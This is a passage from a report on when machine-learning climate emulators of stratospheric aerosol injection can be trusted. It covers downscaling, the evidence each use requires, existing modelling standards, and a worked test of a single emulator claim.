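CarbonPlan, a non-profit that analyses climate data, provides daily output from two climate models, downscaled from one-degree grids to 0.25° (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026, *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*). The data cover the historical period, a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario and stratospheric aerosol injection, and the data and code are open. The team used two statistical methods, BCSD and QDMSD, and left out dynamical downscaling because it takes far more computing.

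BCSD (bias correction and spatial disaggregation) usually starts with quantile mapping, which finds where a simulated value ranks in the model's own past and replaces it with the observed value of the same rank. BCSD then adds local detail from observations. Quantile delta mapping, the basis of QDMSD, instead adds the model's change at each rank to the observed value of that rank.

The choice of bias-correction method can alter the size of a projected change. Suppose a model's 90th-percentile summer day warms from 30 °C to 32 °C, and 32 °C was the 97th percentile in the model's past. In observations, the 90th and 97th percentiles are 33 °C and 36 °C. Quantile mapping gives 36 °C, a warming of 3 K, while quantile delta mapping gives 33 + 2 = 35 °C, which keeps the model's warming of 2 K.

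One aim of the release is to support research on how much uncertainty downscaling adds. Two models and two methods give four versions of each result, which a user can compare. The figures below are invented and show the change in the number of days a year above 35 °C in one city.

| | BCSD | QDMSD |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −12 | −9 |
| Model B | −5 | −4 |

On average, switching models changes the result by 6 days and switching methods changes it by 2. The effect of the method also depends on the model (3 days in A but 1 in B), so adding separate variances for model and method would miss part of the spread. Estimating extremes also requires several runs of each model, because *Downscaling with AI reveals large role of internal variability in fine-scale projections* (2026) found that chance variation matters a great deal at local scales.

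However, both methods take their local detail from past observations and assume it still applies. In the mountain example, both would put too little rain on the eastern side, and their close agreement would look reassuring. Finding that error would require simulating the injection at high resolution and checking the downscaled rain against the result.

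## Deciding what an emulator may be used for

An emulator that is good enough for a classroom may be too unreliable for a government deciding whether to inject sulphur. The evidence a use requires depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and on whether people could use a full simulation to find the mistake before anyone acts on it. The table compares five uses. Its last column is this report's proposal, not a published standard.

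| Use | Cost of a wrong answer | Can a full simulation catch it first? | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | A misunderstanding that a teacher can correct | Yes, often an existing one | Right sign and rough size for each effect taught |
| Narrowing a list of scenarios | Wasted computing time, or a good scheme that nobody looks at again | Yes for the schemes kept, no for those dropped | Correct ranking of held-out parent runs, plus full runs of some dropped schemes |
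| Impact assessment | Wrong estimates of harvests or water supply, which other people then reuse | Yes, if someone runs the same scheme | Parent runs of that scheme from several models, covering every variable the impact model needs |
| Advice on whether to deploy | Harm to many people, possibly in several countries | Yes, there is time | Full simulations from several independently built models and observations of real aerosols, with emulators only in support |
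| Steering a deployment | Harm that begins before anyone notices the error | Only partly, because the real climate may respond differently | Long trials in which the emulator steers climate models it never trained on |

### Where a mistake would go unnoticed

Teaching requires the least evidence that an emulator is reliable, but it still requires some. Three of the AIMIP models simulated cooling over land when the sea warmed, which would teach students something false. Anyone can also copy a map from a public tool into a policy briefing, so it makes sense to print the name of the parent model and the emulator's main limits on the map itself.

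When a group uses an emulator to narrow a list of schemes, full simulation can catch the emulator's mistakes only among the schemes that remain. Suppose the group cuts 1,000 schemes to 20 and then runs those 20 in full. A bad scheme among the 20 wastes some computing time, but if the emulator wrongly dropped a good scheme, no later step will reveal the mistake because that scheme is never simulated in full.

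The group can estimate how often this happens by also simulating a random sample of the dropped schemes. If n such runs turn up no good scheme, then with 95% confidence the share of good schemes among those dropped is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% for ten runs and about 10% for 30. Ten runs of 35 years each would take about 22 days at CM4's speed and would still give only weak reassurance.

Impact studies pass an emulator's errors on to people who never used it. They also need variables that many emulators lack. For example, an aerosol layer would change the amount of diffuse sunlight, which affects both crop growth and solar power. Visioni and colleagues therefore ask modelling groups to save this variable, which standard data requests sometimes omit. A crop study that takes only temperature and rainfall from an emulator misses the effect of diffuse sunlight, however accurate those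 two variables are.

There is no good reason to base advice on deployment on an emulator alone, because there is time to check its results with a physical climate model. A 35-year run takes about two days at CM4's speed. Models with detailed aerosol chemistry are slower, but even several months would be short compared with the time governments would probably take to decide. Emulators can still be used to choose which scenarios to run and to estimate how much the results vary by chance.

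Steering is different because the emulator's errors would affect the real climate. A controller that compares the observed temperature with the target would correct some of them. In test runs described by Visioni and colleagues, injecting 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide at high latitudes cooled the planet by 1.0 °C from a height of 15 km, but by only 0.6 °C from 13 km, which is about as high as large jetliners can fly. Suppose operators use an emulator trained on the 15 km runs and inject 6 million tonnes a year to cool the planet by 0.5 °C, but their aircraft reach only 13 km. The planet would cool by only 0.3 °C. After some years, the controller would detect the 0.2 °C shortfall and raise the injection to about 10 million tonnes a year.

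The global temperature would then be right, but with two-thirds more sulphur than planned. The controller would not correct side effects it doesn't measure, such as a shift in rainfall. Trials in unfamiliar climate models would show how well the whole system copes with such surprises. These trials should last decades, because Lee and colleagues found that a controller's own corrections can help push the Atlantic circulation into one state or another.

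### What the existing standards require

CMIP, which coordinates climate model comparisons worldwide and is now in its seventh phase (CMIP7), sets common experiments, as does GeoMIP. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to test learned climate models. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) sets general rules for simulations that inform important decisions. None of these four sources sets a pass mark for a learned emulator of an untried intervention.

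| Standard | Does it cover learned emulators? | Does it cover an untried intervention? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMIP's 2026 protocol | Only as a use for its simulations | Yes | None for emulators |
| CMIP7 core experiments | Only if they can run the experiments | No | None |
| Ullrich and colleagues | Yes | Only as an open question | None |
| NASA | Yes, as surrogate models | In principle, since it covers any simulation | Each project sets its own |

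Under GeoMIP's protocol, modelling groups first do preparatory runs totalling at least 105 simulated years to measure how their model responds to sulphur injection or cloud brightening. Each main experiment then holds the global temperature near its 2020–2039 average by injecting sulphur at 30°N and 30°S, injecting it at 60°N and 60°S in spring and early summer, or brightening clouds. Another run stops the 30° injection abruptly at the end of 2084 and simulates at least 15 more years.

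Visioni and colleagues recommend the preparatory runs as training data for emulators but don't specify how to test the emulators. A developer could easily build a test from their protocol by training an emulator on the preparatory runs and comparing its predictions with the main experiments, which increase the injection gradually and in some cases continue to 2150. The abrupt stop would be an especially useful test of how quickly the emulator responds. Visioni and colleagues also suggest using that run to help emulate gentler phase-outs, so developers would have to choose between training and testing on it.

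CMIP's core experiments include a steady pre-industrial climate, the historical period, carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, and an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues describe reproducing them as a near-term goal for emulators that include an ocean. They also say that AI benchmarks such as AIMIP complement but don't replace CMIP7's experiments. An emulator that did well on all the core experiments would show that it can handle carbon dioxide over long periods. But none of them includes deliberate injection, so they would provide little evidence about how the emulator would handle a lasting sulphate layer.

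Ullrich and colleagues want developers of learned models to draw on decades of experience comparing climate models, use simplified tests, compare their models with physics-based ones and agree on a common set of measures. They also want a trusted independent party to run the comparisons, partly so that developers can't publish only the scores that make their model look good.

One simplified test of a weather model starts from an atmosphere that is the same all the way around each circle of latitude, then adds a small disturbance. The model uses a spherical Fourier neural operator, the kind of network behind ACE2. It produced a realistic wave, but because it had learned the Earth's geography as part of the weather, the outlines of continents and mountains soon appeared in the results, even though the starting conditions contained none.

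Another proposed test is to disturb a single grid point and check that the effect doesn't spread faster than physics allows. Sound travels roughly 7,000 km in ACE2's six-hour step, so a pressure disturbance shouldn't affect anything beyond that distance in one step. The test is useful for a network in which distant places can affect each other within a single step.

The tests listed by Ullrich and colleagues include the rule that global rainfall should increase by about 1–2% for each kelvin of warming. An emulator that predicted rainfall from temperature alone could pass this test but would miss the loss of rainfall under stratospheric aerosol injection. The list is a sensible starting point for greenhouse warming, but emulators of geoengineering need additional tests. Ullrich and colleagues seem to recognise this, as they call the role of learned models in studying tipping points and "what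 if" science unclear and say that such questions may require physics-based modelling.

### Applying NASA's standard to sulphur injection

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. The standard has 43 requirements. How strictly a project should follow them depends on how much the simulation influences a decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be. ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, ranks uses of a model by the same two factors.

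NASA combines the ratings in a coloured grid. Teaching would be green, the least demanding colour, even if students relied only on the emulator, because the consequences are negligible. A decision that could lead to deaths is red unless the decision makers have at least some test data from the real system. Nobody has such data for a sustained injection programme, so advice on deployment would be red no matter how many model results supported it.

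NASA's standard allows developers to validate a surrogate model, its term for a fast stand-in, against a more detailed one. But the detailed model has to meet the same level of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 4. An emulator whose only evidence comes from the detailed model it imitates therefore can't score higher than that model.

An emulator of sulphur injection would probably score 2 at best, even if it copied its parent model perfectly. Levels 3 and 4 require measurements from the real system, and level 2 requires measurements from a similar one. Pinatubo might qualify as similar for some variables, such as short-term cooling. That would be harder to argue for the aerosol layer itself, because all six models in Quaglia and colleagues' comparison lost tropical sulphate too quickly.

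NASA requires a project to record its own acceptance criteria and to warn decision makers about any that the model fails to meet, but doesn't specify what level the project must reach. Reports must also give the uncertainty or state clearly that no estimate exists. NASA recommends including dissenting technical opinions.

When a project uses a model outside the conditions in which it passed its tests, NASA requires a warning on the results that states which limit the project exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. Reflective isn't bound by this rule, but a similar warning would be useful on its simulator's 65-year custom projections. It would say that they run 30 years longer than the training simulations and may miss slow changes in the ocean.

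The standard has a gap for learned models. Its ratings for development data cover where the data came from and how accurate they are, but not whether the causes varied independently. The data behind ACE2-SHiELD could have scored well even though carbon dioxide and sea temperature were confounded.

### A roadmap without a threshold

Reflective's research roadmap includes emulators that would predict how injection affects surface climate, and later ones for impacts such as crop yields and fire risk. Reflective lists three tasks: building a training dataset, designing and training the models, and validation, which it describes only as "validating the emulators". The final product is a set of public tools that people outside science could use to explore injection strategies.

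A roadmap needn't contain a full test protocol, but it would be better to publish test criteria before training begins, because a developer who chooses them afterwards can pick ones the emulator already meets. The two criteria proposed here would be a reasonable start.

- On injection runs held out of training, the emulator's typical error should be no more than half the typical difference between parent models. If the two errors are independent, the emulator then increases the combined uncertainty by at most 12%, since √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12.
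- The emulator should beat pattern scaling on the same runs. If it doesn't, the simpler method is easier to check and just as good.

Reflective's *Multi-scale modeling system* describes a more ambitious project that would link AI models of aerosol particles, aircraft plumes, stratospheric winds and regional climate. A pilot would first connect the particles to the large-scale circulation, and the project would add the other parts "once validated". The plan similarly doesn't specify what result would count as success.

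### The argument over what emulators are for

Reflective argues for emulators largely because they are fast. Researchers chose the scenarios for GeoMIP's last round in 2015, finished the simulations in 2019 and published the first paper in 2021. That pace makes it hard to explore many injection strategies or to run enough simulations to separate their effects from chance.

In *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a set of interviews published by Carbon Brief, Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office argues for using AI to emulate or accelerate existing climate models. He thinks this could make information about climate risks much cheaper and more widely available, while keeping the physical understanding that gives people confidence in projections. Such a tool could help a country without a supercomputer examine a geoengineering scheme that another country had proposed, provided the tool was accurate for the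 region in question.

Gavin Schmidt also favors using emulators to tune climate models, fill in scenarios and produce larger ensembles. But he says emulators trained on ERA5 give mostly unreliable responses in tests such as uniform ocean warming, because they have learned correlations rather than physics. He concludes that physics-based models are still necessary. Cox and colleagues likewise want to use machine learning for tuning and physics-based models for projections.

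Clark and colleagues' emulator, coupled to a slab ocean, reproduced its parent model's response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, so Schmidt is wrong that no current emulator has a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide. But the result supports his larger point, because it depended on specially designed runs of a physics-based model and on further runs to check the answer. An emulator of sulphur injection would depend on such models even more, because they are the only source of data on sustained injection.

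A third option is to put machine learning inside a physics-based model. Beucler and colleagues describe how the Climate Modeling Alliance, which builds such a model, calculates radiation from known physics and uses learned components for processes such as turbulence around clouds. The group also uses a learned model of snow, reasoning that today's range of latitudes and altitudes probably already includes the conditions snow will be exposed to in a warmer world.

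This gives a useful test of where a learned component is safe. Snow plausibly passes, but a lasting sulphate layer doesn't, because no place on Earth has one today. However, Schmidt reports that hybrid models are still mostly experimental and that their learned parts sometimes fail or produce nonsense.

Tandon lists overreliance on unverified results among the risks of AI in climate science. Ullrich and colleagues think scientists are right to doubt that emulators will work beyond their training data, especially when the forcing changes. Reflective warns visitors to its simulator that the results aren't predictions. That helps, but visitors still can't tell from the warning which of two maps to trust more.

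The fear that research tools could bring deployment closer is more political. In *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles from Carnegie Europe, Lazard (2026) describes states and companies that increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, while governance lags behind. A government or company could use a fast tool to find a favourable map and publish it before anyone checks it. This is an inference from the politics, not a finding about emulators. Critics could use the same tool to look for harm that a promoter had left out.

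Reflective's case for using emulators because they are fast is convincing when the goal is to narrow a list of options that full simulations will then test. It is much weaker for decisions about deployment, because a few months of computing would not be the main source of delay. Public access to the tool seems worthwhile for both supporters and opponents, but only if its limits are as easy to see as its maps.

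### Testing one claim

Suppose an emulator of CESM2 predicts that injecting sulphur dioxide all year at 30°N and 30°S (strategy A) dries the Sahel less than injecting it in spring and early summer at 60°N and 60°S (strategy C). This result is invented, but both strategies are in GeoMIP's protocol.

The claim should first specify that the strategies are compared at equal global temperature, and state the season, the years and the background emissions. Across the four models that have run both strategies, C needed 1.56 to 1.76 times as much sulphur as A to reach the same global temperature. With the same amount of sulphur, C would cool the planet less and might dry the Sahel less for that reason alone.

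The following evidence would support it. The numerical thresholds are proposals made here.

- **Relevant training data.** The emulator has trained on injections at both pairs of latitudes, at the right heights and in the right seasons.
- **The same ranking in the parent.** CESM2 runs of both strategies, kept out of training, also show less drying under A. The difference should be at least twice its standard deviation from chance. If one 20-year rainfall average varies by 0.10 mm a day, and each strategy has three runs, the difference between their averages varies by 0.10 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.08 mm a day. A difference of 0.20 mm would pass, and one of 0.10 mm would not.
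- **The same ranking in other parents.** At least four models agree, and each simulates its own aerosol. GeoMIP allows models without an aerosol scheme to borrow CESM2's aerosol layer, and those models can't provide independent evidence about where the particles go.
- **A mechanism.** The parent runs show why the rainfall differs, and the emulator's result doesn't come from a correction to its water budget.

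Agreement among models is weaker evidence when there are fewer of them. GeoMIP's maps of temperature change treat a result as uncertain only where fewer than three of the four models agree on its sign. If each model's sign were decided by a coin toss, at least three of the four would match a prediction made in advance 31% of the time, and all four would match it 6% of the time. Real models share code and assumptions, so even agreement among all four is weaker evidence than the 6% figure suggests.

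In CESM2, strategy A already cools the Northern Hemisphere too much, and strategy C cools its high latitudes even more. Tropical rain tends to move towards the warmer hemisphere, so the extra northern cooling could plausibly shift rain away from the Sahel. In UKESM1 and MIROC-ES2H, however, A leaves the Arctic too warm and C brings it closer to the target. The rain belt might respond differently in those models, so they would be a good test.

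A clear reversal in the held-out CESM2 runs would refute the emulator's claim. If CESM2 confirmed the ranking but UKESM1 clearly reversed it, the emulator would still reproduce CESM2 well, but its claim would have to be narrowed to "A dries the Sahel less than C in CESM2". Researchers could use that narrower claim to decide what to simulate next, but it would be a poor basis for advising farmers in the Sahel.
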